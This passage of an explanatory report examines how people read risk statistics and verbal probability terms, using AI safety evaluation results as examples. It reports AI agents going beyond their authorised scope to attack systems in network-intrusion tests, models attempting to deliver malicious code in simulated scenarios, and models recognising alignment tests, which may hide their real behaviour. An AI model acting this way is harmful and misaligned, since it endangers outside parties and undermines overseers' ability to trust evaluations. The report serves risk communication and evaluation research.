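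Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants working software has good reason to count it that way. A researcher who wants to know the most the model could do learns less from that rule, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate also depends partly on the test.

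### From a test to ordinary use

UK AISI's test differed from ordinary use in several ways that probably raised the rate. The task was to break into networks, and it was hard. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. The institute had also opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters to draw out the models' full capabilities. These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

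Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion about separate incidents in tests of its own models. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the tests lacked its products' safeguards. This judgement is plausible, but it is not a measured rate, and it comes from a company that sells the model.

Two tests of the same model can give very different frequencies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a later study by UK AISI researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside party, in 60% of samples, but in the 122-run test it had taken unsanctioned actions of any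 kind in only 21% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the most serious stage in 7% of samples, and the other models ranged from 0% to 32%.

A test can also produce a lower rate than ordinary use would. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, all newer than Mythos 5, reached the most serious stage in at most 1% of samples. They also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

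The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its samples that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than possible harm, so its rate could be even higher where the obstacles are smaller.

A rate alone also does not give the number of incidents. Suppose people give an agent 10 million tasks a month, and 1 in 1,000 resembles the institute's challenges. Suppose also that the agent goes beyond its scope in 8.2% of those, and safeguards stop 90% of those attempts. That leaves 82 incidents a month, or 0.00082% of all tasks. Only the 8.2% comes from the test, so a reader who wants to estimate real-world harm has to find the other figures elsewhere.

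### Large counts and small denominators

Psychologists have studied how people read frequencies mainly with lotteries, diseases and accidents, not with claims about AI.

Studies commonly find *denominator neglect*, the tendency to give the count too much weight and the total too little. In *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad describe a 1992 experiment in which people could draw from a bowl with 10 winning beans out of 100 or one with 1 winning bean out of 10. They preferred the bowl with 10 winning beans, although they knew that both gave them a 10% chance.

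How an author describes the other outcomes can also affect how likely an event seems. In another experiment that Windschitl and colleagues describe, a girl was about to draw a cookie from a jar of nine, two of which were chocolate chip. People were less confident that she would get a chocolate-chip cookie when the other seven were all oatmeal than when they were seven different kinds. Similarly, unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 runs, might seem less likely if the author reports "112 runs without an unsanctioned action" than if the author divides those 112 into solved, abandoned and timed-out runs.

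The *1-in-X effect* is the tendency to see a risk written as "1 in 12" as larger than the same risk written as "10 in 120". Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity*, found that the "1 in X" wording leads people to overestimate health risks. People also overestimated the chance of severe outcomes, but the two effects were independent, so "1 in X" raised the perceived risk whether the outcome was mild or severe.

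The two findings predict opposite reactions to UK AISI's result. If readers react as people did to the beans, "10 of 122 runs" should seem worse than "1 in 12". The 1-in-X effect predicts that "about 1 out of 12 runs", the wording in CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests*, would seem worse. People in the bean experiment chose a bowl in the hope of winning, while people in the 1-in-X experiments judged a health risk. Nobody can say which effect is stronger for AI results without a direct test. "8.2%" avoids both wordings, but readers can't tell from it whether the testers made 122 runs or 12,200.

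### Natural frequencies

Frequencies do help with one kind of problem, where people have to combine several rates. Skubisz, Reimer and Hoffrage, in *Communicating Quantitative Risk Information*, use the example of a man in a low-risk group who tests positive for HIV. In his group, 0.01% of men are infected. The test detects 99.9% of infections and gives a false positive for 0.01% of uninfected men. Many people, including doctors, conclude that he almost certainly has HIV.

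The answer is easier to see by counting people. Out of 10,000 such men, one has HIV and tests positive. About one of the other 9,999 also tests positive. Only one of these two men is infected, so a man who tests positive has a 50% chance of having HIV.

The same method works for an AI monitor that flags attempts to get around safety controls. In an invented example, 100 out of a million outputs contain such an attempt. The monitor flags 99 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, or 1%, so only about 1 flag in 102 is correct. A reader who knew only that the monitor "catches 99% of attempts and has a 1% false alarm rate" might have trusted almost every flag.

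These counts help because they are *natural frequencies*, which come from counting cases as they occur in one population. Skubisz and colleagues contrast them with counts from a study that deliberately recruits 100 sick people and 100 healthy ones. Those counts cannot show how common the disease is, because the researchers set the proportion of sick people. "10 of 122" is closer to this second kind of count, despite looking like a natural frequency. The institute chose the tasks and conditions, so readers cannot treat the result as a base rate for ordinary use.

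Skubisz and colleagues also warn about relative figures. Breast cancer screening that reduces deaths over ten years from 4 in 1,000 women to 3 in 1,000 cuts the risk by 25%, but saves only one woman in 1,000. People favour a treatment more when they read the relative figure. Anthropic reported a fall from 21% to 3.1% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in the weakened sandbox, which is a relative reduction of 85% and an absolute reduction of about 18 percentage points. A fall from 0.021% to 0.0031% would also be a relative reduction of 85%, but it would prevent only about 2 events in 10,000 runs.

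### Comparison with another group's rate

Most people don't know whether 8.2% is high for an AI agent, so they are likely to compare it with whatever other rate they see. Windschitl and colleagues tested this in 2002 with invented diseases. In their first experiment, 188 students read that two diseases each affected 12% of women. One disease affected 4% of men and the other 20%, and the researchers swapped these rates between two groups of students. The students then chose the more likely diagnosis for a woman who had one of the two diseases.

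Students chose between two diseases for a female patient. Both diseases were equally common in women, so the rates in men were irrelevant. Yet 71% of students chose a particular disease when it affected 4% of men, compared with 44% when it affected 20% of men. They also rated women as less vulnerable to a disease when it was more common in men. Judgments shifted similarly for a much rarer disease, with a rate of 1 in 900, depending on whether the comparison group's rate was 1 in 200 or 1 in 300,000.

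Faulty memory does not seem to be the main cause. For three of the four diseases, the comparison rate had no significant effect on the rate students recalled for the target group. They could remember 12% correctly and still feel differently about it depending on the comparison. A table of AI models could easily have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7% in the simulated scenarios might seem reassuring beside Mythos 5's 60% but worrying beside GPT-5.5's 0%, although the chance of an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol is the same in both comparisons.

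### When the outcome is frightening

People sometimes pay less attention to a probability when the outcome provokes strong feelings. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

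In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) looked for the same effect in more realistic risk information. In their first study, 85 psychology students saw graphs of how a risk increased with exposure. The graphs all showed the same data, but the labels described either lung cancer from smoking or car crashes from speeding. Students rated how risky and how safe each level of exposure was and how important it was to stay below it, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

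The students rated lung cancer as riskier than car crashes overall, but their cancer ratings rose less between the low and high risk levels. Heard and Rakow classed this difference as large (η² = 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1). The risk level still had a large effect on the cancer ratings (η² = 0.61, compared with 0.73 for car crashes), so the students did not ignore probability. The cancer result is much weaker than the one for the electric shock.

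The second study divided 100 students and staff into three groups, who read the information in a graph, a table or a single sentence. Across all three formats, the difference between cancer and car crashes was smaller than in the first study (η² = 0.08). The results for each format were:

| Format | Effect size (η²) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 0.18 | Yes |
| Table | 0.10 | No |
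| Graph | 0.01 | No |

The differences between the formats were not statistically significant, so the second study doesn't show that graphs solve the problem. The groups had only about 30 people each, and Heard and Rakow acknowledge that the study had little power to detect such differences. The first study also used graphs and found a large effect, so the near-zero result in the second study's graph group is a failure to replicate it.

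The standardised effects in the second study weaken the case further, because moving from the low to the high risk level had almost the same effect for cancer (d = 1.16) as for car crashes (d = 1.13). Cancer ratings were higher than car crash ratings at the low level but not at the high one. The rating scale could explain some of this pattern, since ratings that start high have less room to rise. People may also have assumed different starting risks, because the information gave only how many times the risk increased.

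Attacks on real people by an AI agent might provoke strong feelings. If the weaker effect also applies here, readers will still see a rate of 60% as worse than one of 0.3%, but the gap will seem smaller than it would for a dull failure such as a misfiled invoice. Heard and Rakow found the clearest effect when a single sentence gave one rate, which is also how many readers will first see an evaluation result.

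## How readers understand graded words such as "low risk" and "cannot rule out"

A graded word ranks a risk, but readers have to decide for themselves what each rank means. "Low" is below "moderate" on any scale, yet one reader may take it to mean a 1 in 20 chance and another 1 in 10,000. Psychologists measure these differences by asking people to give a percentage for each word. They have done this mostly with climate forecasts, intelligence reports and medicine leaflets, not with claims about AI, so applying their results to system cards is an inference.

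*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person uses words such as "likely" fairly consistently but that people differ widely from one another. One reader might always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. Other researchers doubt that individuals are consistent, because the same person may read a word differently in a new context. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several and shows that "likely" covers 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, but 60% to 90% for NATO.

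### The climate panel's "likely" and "very unlikely"

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as its authors intend. In the study, 223 people from a university community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the panel's conversion table at any time. Two more groups saw a range of percentages beside each word; one group saw the panel's own range and the other saw a narrower one.

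| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences didn't include a range, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some sentences contained double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming", which may have confused people. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives are probably not the main cause.

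Printing the numerical range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as a probability below 70%, and Budescu and colleagues doubt that the panel meant anything so low. They call this an "illusion of communication", in which writers and readers each assume that everyone understands the word as they do, so neither notices the misunderstanding.

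A later and much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the word appeared alone, only 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" matched the official meaning. Adding the official numerical range beside the word raised these shares to 32% and 37%. The gains were smaller for "unlikely" (37% to 43%) and "likely" (38% to 48%), and most estimates for all four terms still fell outside the range shown.

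Budescu suggests changing the official meanings to fit ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American participants' answers and tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's. The drawback is that people rarely use any word to mean a very small chance. In research cited in *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), patients gave the lowest figures to "rarely" (7.5%) and "almost never" (9.9%). A scale built on such answers would have no term for the rate of workarounds that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, which was below 0.01%.

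### "Common" side effects

The European Commission recommended a set of words in 1998 for describing how often side effects occur. "Common" means in at least 1% but fewer than 10% of patients, and "rare" means in at least 0.01% but fewer than 0.1%. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, asked more than 750 people in four studies to estimate the chance of a side effect from either a word or a number. The words led people to overestimate the risk so much that the researchers advised against using the words in leaflets until someone had studied how patients taking the drugs understood them.

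A later trial did that with 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Some patients read about constipation and others about pancreatitis, and each saw either the official word or a percentage. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this trial.

| Side effect | Word | Percentage | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the percentage |
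|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The patients who saw percentages overestimated too, and those who read 0.04% gave estimates that averaged more than 50 times that figure. Averages exaggerate this kind of error because guesses can be far above 0.04% but not far below it. With about 30 patients in each group, a single guess of 50% adds 1.7 percentage points to the average. Still, wrong answers are common. Büchter and colleagues combined ten trials and found that, in those that reported the figure, only 9% to 50% of participants who saw a number gave the correct probability afterwards.

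Across those trials, people who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its likelihood about 35 percentage points higher than people who were given a number. For "rare", the difference was about 10 points. People who saw numbers also said they were more willing to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was common. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, and nearly all the participants were imagining that they needed the drug, so the effect on what real patients do is less certain.

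People read IPCC terms as closer to the middle of the scale than their official meanings, so they underestimate "very likely" and overestimate "very unlikely". The same tendency probably explains the medicine results. Even "very common" officially begins at 10%, so readers who move any of the side-effect terms towards the middle will usually overestimate the risk. If people do the same with AI reports, "low" and "very low" will alarm readers more than developers intend, while "high" may alarm them less.

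People apply these words to much lower frequencies than they infer when they read them. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients saw a frequency and chose the EU term that described it. For 1 in 200 (0.5%), which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official term. Yet the statin patients took "common" to mean 34% on average. This gap resembles the one for generics, which people accept at a lower prevalence than they infer from them, although the two figures here come from different people doing different tasks.

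### Does a number beside the word help?

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of supplying the numbers. The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought each author meant. The US intelligence standard defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. An answer of 1% to 15% would share 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

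| How participants could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link or a pop-up ever used it. If a developer defines "low" only in an appendix to a 200-page system card, few readers will probably find the definition. The overlap scores were higher than in a similar study of the IPCC's terms, and Wintle and colleagues think this is partly because the intelligence ranges don't overlap with one another. The IPCC's "likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything that is "very likely".

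Research on drug side effects is less favorable to combining words with numbers. European regulators recommend expressions such as "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". In a trial of 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, adding the word to the number raised participants' estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel they were asked about, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Peter Knapp, who led the research, acknowledges in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online.

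These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Budescu and Wintle found that adding a number to a word improved people's estimates, while Knapp found that adding a word to a number made people think the risk was higher. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* supports the first result, with two studies in which words alone produced higher expectations of side effects than words with numbers. Evidence on the second is more limited, as the review found only two studies that compared words with numbers to numbers alone. One had mixed results and the other showed no sign of a difference.

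A developer who already has a defensible frequency gains little accuracy by adding the word "low" to it, and may lose some. A developer who still wants to use "low" should put a range beside it each time.

### Words that point up and words that point down

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but lead people to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

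The usual explanation is that "some possibility" makes people think of reasons why the treatment might work, while "quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it might not. "A small chance" and "unlikely" differ in the same way. If the finding carries over to AI, "there is a small chance that the model will sabotage its tests" should worry readers more than "the model is unlikely to sabotage its tests", even if both writers have 5% in mind. A table that converts phrases to percentages would not show this difference, because both phrases would have the same entry.

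Negative wording also makes readers disagree more. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the best estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety reports, which mostly describe events developers hope will not happen.

"Cannot rule out" gives readers almost no information about how likely something is. Strictly, it applies to any probability above zero, so a developer could write "we cannot rule out that the model can build a working cyberweapon" whether the probability was 0.1% or 60%. That sentence makes readers think about the model succeeding, while "we have no clear evidence that the model can build a working cyberweapon" could describe the same test results but would make them think about it failing. None of these experiments tested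 either phrase, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### When the outcome is worse

The *severity effect* is the tendency to read the same word as a higher chance when the outcome is worse. If a doctor tells one patient that a drug will "possibly" disturb her sleep and another that it will "possibly" make him deaf, the second may infer a higher probability.

One explanation is that people soften bad news out of tact, so the patient may suspect that "possibly" means "probably". Clelland found that speakers do use words such as "some" and "many" to play down threatening health news. But when people read that "a few" patients would suffer a severe side effect, they considered the wording tactful and did not think the side effect any more likely. Tact alone therefore can't explain the effect, which doesn't occur with every vague word.

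Studies of medicine leaflets have found the opposite. According to *How does the side effect information in patient information leaflets influence people's side-effect expectations?*, readers generally give higher estimates of likelihood for mild side effects than for severe ones. A likely reason is that patients know headaches are more common than organ failure and interpret the frequency word accordingly. If so, severity raises the estimate while expected rarity lowers it, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

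Most readers have no such experience of an AI system causing a catastrophe, so they have less to keep their estimates low. They could also count the severity twice. A developer who grades a risk as "low" may already have considered both the likelihood of the harm and its severity. A reader who takes "low" to describe only the likelihood, and then raises her estimate because the harm is terrible, will end up with a higher risk than the developer meant.

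### "Possibly carcinogenic"

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, such as those from mobile phones, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". "Possibly" describes how strong the evidence is that the fields can cause cancer, not how many phone users would develop it. A reader who takes the phrase to mean "phone users may well get cancer" has mistaken a hazard classification for an estimate of risk.

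In *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2023) tested whether clearer wording would keep readers from extending the claim beyond mobile phones. They randomly assigned 629 people to read one of three texts: an excerpt from IARC's press release, the same excerpt with a passage explaining that the assessment applied only to mobile phones, or a version reworded to refer to fields "from mobile phones" each time. Before and after reading, participants rated the risk from phones and similar devices, mobile phone masts and high-voltage power lines.

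Ratings rose for every source in all three groups, and the groups did not differ afterwards. Neither the added explanation nor the rewritten text stopped people from becoming more worried about masts and power lines. The experiment had no group that read nothing about cancer, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the press release and how much from answering the same questions twice. It also varied only which sources the claim covered, and did not test the effect of explaining the difference between hazard and risk. It is good evidence that a small clarification may fail, but only indirect evidence that people read hazard grades as risk grades.

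In a study of how people perceive risk from electromagnetic fields, participants who strongly believed that a risk from phones would apply to other sources gave higher risk ratings to every source except phones. *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a summary by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, concludes that holding this belief less strongly reduces risk perception. The data don't establish this, because the researchers measured the belief instead of assigning it. People who were already anxious about radiation may have been more inclined to generalise from phones to other sources.

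OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability is also a hazard grade, and a customer could make the same mistake and conclude that an attack is probable. The phone experiment suggests that a sentence explaining the rating's limits may not be enough to prevent this.

### When a word is the honest choice

The IPCC described probabilities in words because, as Budescu and colleagues explain, some of the events in its reports are ambiguous, the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure, and scientists may give quite different probabilities for the same event. Authors who disagree about the number can still agree on a word, and readers can see from the word that no single figure sums up the evidence.

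Precise numbers can also mislead. Suppose a developer has never seen its model cause a catastrophe and asks five employees how likely one is. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, and the developer publishes the average, 2.5%. Readers could easily take this for a measured rate like "10 of 122 runs", when it mostly reflects one employee's estimate of 10%. They would learn more about the evidence from "Low, and our staff disagree about how low".

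Wintle and colleagues describe a similar worry in a Canadian intelligence unit that began adding numbers to its forecasts, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted the numbers at first, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them scientifically. Over the eight-year trial the analysts got used to the numbers, and the head of the project reported that using them made the unit pay more attention to its judgements. This is one participant's account of one unit, but it suggests that the fear of false precision can fade with practice.

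Giving a range answers much of the objection to numbers. Budescu and colleagues recommend fitting the range's width to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and a better-supported one "likely (80%–90%)". In their experiment, participants' lowest and highest values for "very likely" were on average 11 percentage points apart when the sentence gave a narrow range, and 23 points apart when it gave the panel's wide one. The developer in the invented example could write "low (0.01%–10%, staff estimates)", which is very wide but accurate.

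Sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a range. The EU's side-effect scale has a "not known" category for effects whose frequency can't be estimated from the available data. Writers can still say exactly what event they are grading. In the 2009 experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability when the event was vague, "the most extreme hot nights", than when it was a sea-level rise of up to four metres, though the two events also differed in other ways. "The risk of serious misuse is low" leaves readers to define both "serious misuse" and "low". A developer with no defensible number could at least specify the misuse by writing "the risk that someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers is low".

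## How a general statement and a number are combined into one belief

A reader may see "AI agents attack systems outside their tests" in a headline and the UK AI Security Institute's count, 10 of 122 runs, in the article below it. To form a single expectation about what the next agent will do, she has to put a sentence with no quantity on the same scale as a fraction. Two psychologists, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman, have proposed a model in which a generic statement counts as a small number of observed cases. Researchers can use it to calculate what a consistent reader would believe after seeing both claims, and compare that with what people do. The experiments use invented animals, toy machines, vaccines and groceries, so applying their results to AI claims is an inference.

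### A generic as one observed case

*A pragmatic theory of generic language* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) treats a generic as a claim that the prevalence of a property is above a threshold. "Most" has a fixed threshold of one half, but the listener doesn't know the threshold for a generic and regards every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

Suppose the prevalence is 30%. The generic is then true if the threshold is below 30%, and the chance of that is 30%. More generally, the chance that the generic is true at prevalence h is h itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has the listener multiply her prior probability for each prevalence by that chance:

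P(h | generic) ∝ h × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, the reader rescales the results so that they add to 1. For example, a reader who thinks prevalences of 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely expects 50% on average. After she reads a generic, the probabilities of the three values are in the ratio 1:5:9, and her average rises to 71%.

Suppose instead of hearing a generic, she sees one randomly chosen member of the category, and it has the property. The chance of that is also h, so she does the same calculation and reaches the same belief. In this model, reading "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done" has the same effect as watching one agent do one task and falsely report that it finished.

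A fuller version of the model adds a step in which the listener considers why the speaker said the sentence at all. This makes little difference in simple cases. For example, a reader might start out finding every prevalence equally likely (a uniform prior). After she reads a generic, her average estimate of the prevalence is 67% without the extra step and about 69% with it, if the speaker chooses each option in proportion to how informative it is.

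The listener's prior makes much more difference. *Extending our models of predication*, a textbook chapter on the model, splits the prior into two questions about an invented animal, the fep: how likely is it that any feps have wings, and if some do, what percentage have them? Suppose the office manager in the earlier invented example answers the same questions about AI agents. She thinks that 95% of agents never misreport their work and that the other 5% do so in 20% of tasks, so her expected prevalence is 5% × 20%, or 1%. A generic rules out a prevalence of zero, because zero is not above any threshold, so her expected prevalence rises to 20%.

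One sentence has raised her estimate from 1% to 20%, although it counts as only a single case. A reader who was sure that all agents misreport about 1% of tasks would hardly change her estimate. This effect of prior beliefs may explain why people infer such high percentages for invented animals. They probably assume that either no members of a species have purple feathers or nearly all do, so when they read that a species has purple feathers, they infer that nearly all its members do.

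### Why a rare hazard can earn a generic

The model also covers the speaker, who can either say the generic or stay silent. She prefers whichever option makes the listener give more probability to the true prevalence. If she stays silent, the listener keeps her prior, P(h). If she says the generic, the listener's probability becomes h × P(h) divided by m, where m is the average prevalence under the prior. The generic is better than silence when

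h × P(h) ÷ m > P(h), or simply h > m

So a speaker can use the general statement when the prevalence is higher than the listener expected, even if it is below 50%. In the invented example, m is 1%, and the manager's acceptance threshold of 2% is above it. The model therefore predicts that speakers will use the sentence even when the prevalence is low, and that listeners will infer a high prevalence from it. Cella and colleagues found this pattern for animals and groups of people.

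Tessler and Goodman apply the rule to sentences that earlier theories could not easily explain. The prior here covers other kinds of animal, and they assume rough values for the prevalences.

| Sentence | Prevalence | Average the listener expects | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | Far below 5% | Accept |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | Above 5% | Reject |
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | Below 50%, since many kinds lay none | Accept |
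| Robins are female | 50% | About 50% | Neither accept nor reject |
| Sharks don't eat people | 95% | Nearly 100% | Lean towards rejecting |

On this account, "mosquitoes carry malaria" needs no special rule for dangerous properties, because most such properties are rare and a low prevalence is enough to exceed the average. Tessler and Goodman report pilot work in which telling people that a property was dangerous made their priors look like those for rare, distinctive properties. They also allow a second explanation, that people overestimate how often dangerous things happen.

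To test the model, they asked about 100 people to agree or disagree with 30 generics about animals. People agreed about 93% of the time with sentences the researchers had classed as true, 38% of the time with uncertain ones and 8% of the time with false ones. Using priors supplied by other participants, the model accounted for almost all the variation in these judgements. The study by Hermans and colleagues gives the model less support, because a comparison group's rate had only a small effect. The two results do not directly conflict, because a table about one other group may not replace everything a person expects about a property.

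Whether a rate supports a general statement about AI agents depends on what the reader compares them with. Ordinary office software practically never attacks a stranger's computer, so by that comparison a rate of 8.2% is easily enough to support "AI agents attack systems outside their tests". If the reader instead compares GPT-5.6 Sol with other agents under the same test conditions, its 2.9% rate would not support a general statement about that model.

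Tessler and Goodman take h to be what the speaker expects of future cases rather than the past frequency, because people can reject a generic even when every current case fits it. If every current Supreme Court justice happened to have an even social security number, people would still reject "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", since they would expect the next justice to have an even number only half the time. Similarly, an engineer who thinks that misconfigured prompts caused most of the 10 bad runs could accept the count and still reject the generic.

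A rival account makes causes part of a generic's meaning. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, argue that a generic compares a group with its alternatives. "Dutchmen are good sailors" can be true even if few Dutchmen sail well, as long as good sailors are more common among them than elsewhere. In their final version, belonging to the group must also make the property significantly more likely once other causes are held constant. This requirement would give the engineer the same reason to object. But it is only a condition for the sentence to be true, and the observed-case model is more useful for working out how far a reader should move an estimate she already holds.

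### Adding the generic to 10 of 122

If a generic is worth one positive case, a reader can add it to a count. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior. After a positive runs and b negative ones, her average estimate of the prevalence is

(a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2)

The extra 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator come from the prior, which has the same effect as one earlier positive run and one earlier negative run. With 10 positive and 112 negative runs, the result is 11 ÷ 124, or 8.9%. Adding a general statement that counts as one positive run gives 12 ÷ 125, or 9.6%.

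A reader might also give the general statement more weight, or give the count less weight. In the last column below, she treats the 122 runs as if they were 12.2 runs with one positive.

| Weight of the generic | Count at full weight | Count at a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| No generic | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 case | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| 3 cases | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| 10 cases | 15.7% | 49.6% |

These figures are an illustration, not a finding about readers. In this example, a generic statement has little effect on a reader who gives the 122 runs their full weight. Even if she counts the statement as ten cases, her estimate stays below 16%. It reaches about 50% only if she also heavily discounts the runs.

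The uniform prior starts from a higher risk than most people would, since few would expect an agent to attack outsiders in half its runs. Someone whose prior was equivalent to 1 positive run in 100 would reach 5.0% from the count alone. Adding a generic counted as ten cases would nearly double that estimate to 9.1%, which is still low.

### When the generic comes from the same test

All these calculations assume that the general statement brings new evidence, but often it doesn't. If a journalist reads that 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action and writes "AI agents attack systems outside their tests", the sentence is based on the same ten runs. The journalist would have written it after seeing that count whatever the underlying prevalence was, so it adds nothing for a reader who already knows the count. That reader's estimate should stay at 8.9%. Raising it would be *double counting*,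 or treating one piece of evidence as two.

The error grows with repetition. Suppose she reads five articles about the test and counts the general statement in each as three positive runs. She has then added 15 runs that never took place, and her estimate rises to 18.7%, more than twice what the test supports.

Sometimes a general statement contains information beyond the number. The journalist may have seen other tests, or may have spoken to an engineer who has watched agents do this at work. Choosing a general statement can also show that the journalist found 8.2% surprisingly high, which is useful to a reader who has no idea what is normal. The reader can't tell how much to add to the number without knowing what the journalist had seen, and a headline rarely includes that.

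### How many observations a generic is worth

Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum (2020), in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, measured how many observed examples it takes to match the effect of one general statement, or "generic". Participants played an astronaut-scientist on a new planet, where a colleague introduced them to an unfamiliar bird, flower and object. Some participants read only a generic, such as "Feps have white wings". Others saw one, two, three or four feps, all with white wings. The colleague either pointed the feature out deliberately ("I have something to show you") or revealed it by accident when a blanket came off. Everyone then used a slider to rate the chance that another fep would have white wings.

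In the first experiment, with 347 people in the analysis, a generic produced clearly higher answers than one example did. If a generic worked like one case, the answers should have been the same. But the generic also named the feature, while the colleague who showed the example only said "Look at this". The second experiment, with 339 people, removed this difference by having the colleague name the feature too.

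The researchers compared the conditions with *Bayes factors*. Here a factor of 100 means the answers are 100 times likelier if the generic and the examples have the same effect than if their effects differ. A factor far below 1 is evidence that the effects differ.

| Examples seen | Deliberate, feature not named | Deliberate, feature named | Accidental, feature not named | Accidental, feature named |
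|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 730 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,500 | 33 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 2.1 | 1,900 |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that a generic (a general statement such as "Birds fly") shifts belief about as much as two or three deliberate examples. When the colleague in the experiment named the feature, the generic shifted belief about as much as two deliberate examples or three accidental ones.

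The results are stronger evidence against equating a generic with one example than for equating it with any particular larger number. With the feature named, two, three and four deliberate examples all matched the generic. Answers level off as examples are added. Under a uniform prior, two positive cases give an estimate of 75% and four give 83%, so people's answers in those conditions would be hard to tell apart. Participants also never saw a fep without white wings, whereas in a count such as 10 of 122, most of the runs are negative.

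At this rate, a reader who gives the count full weight would raise their estimate from 8.9% to about 11%. The figure in the ten-case row of the earlier table is far higher than the experiment supports.

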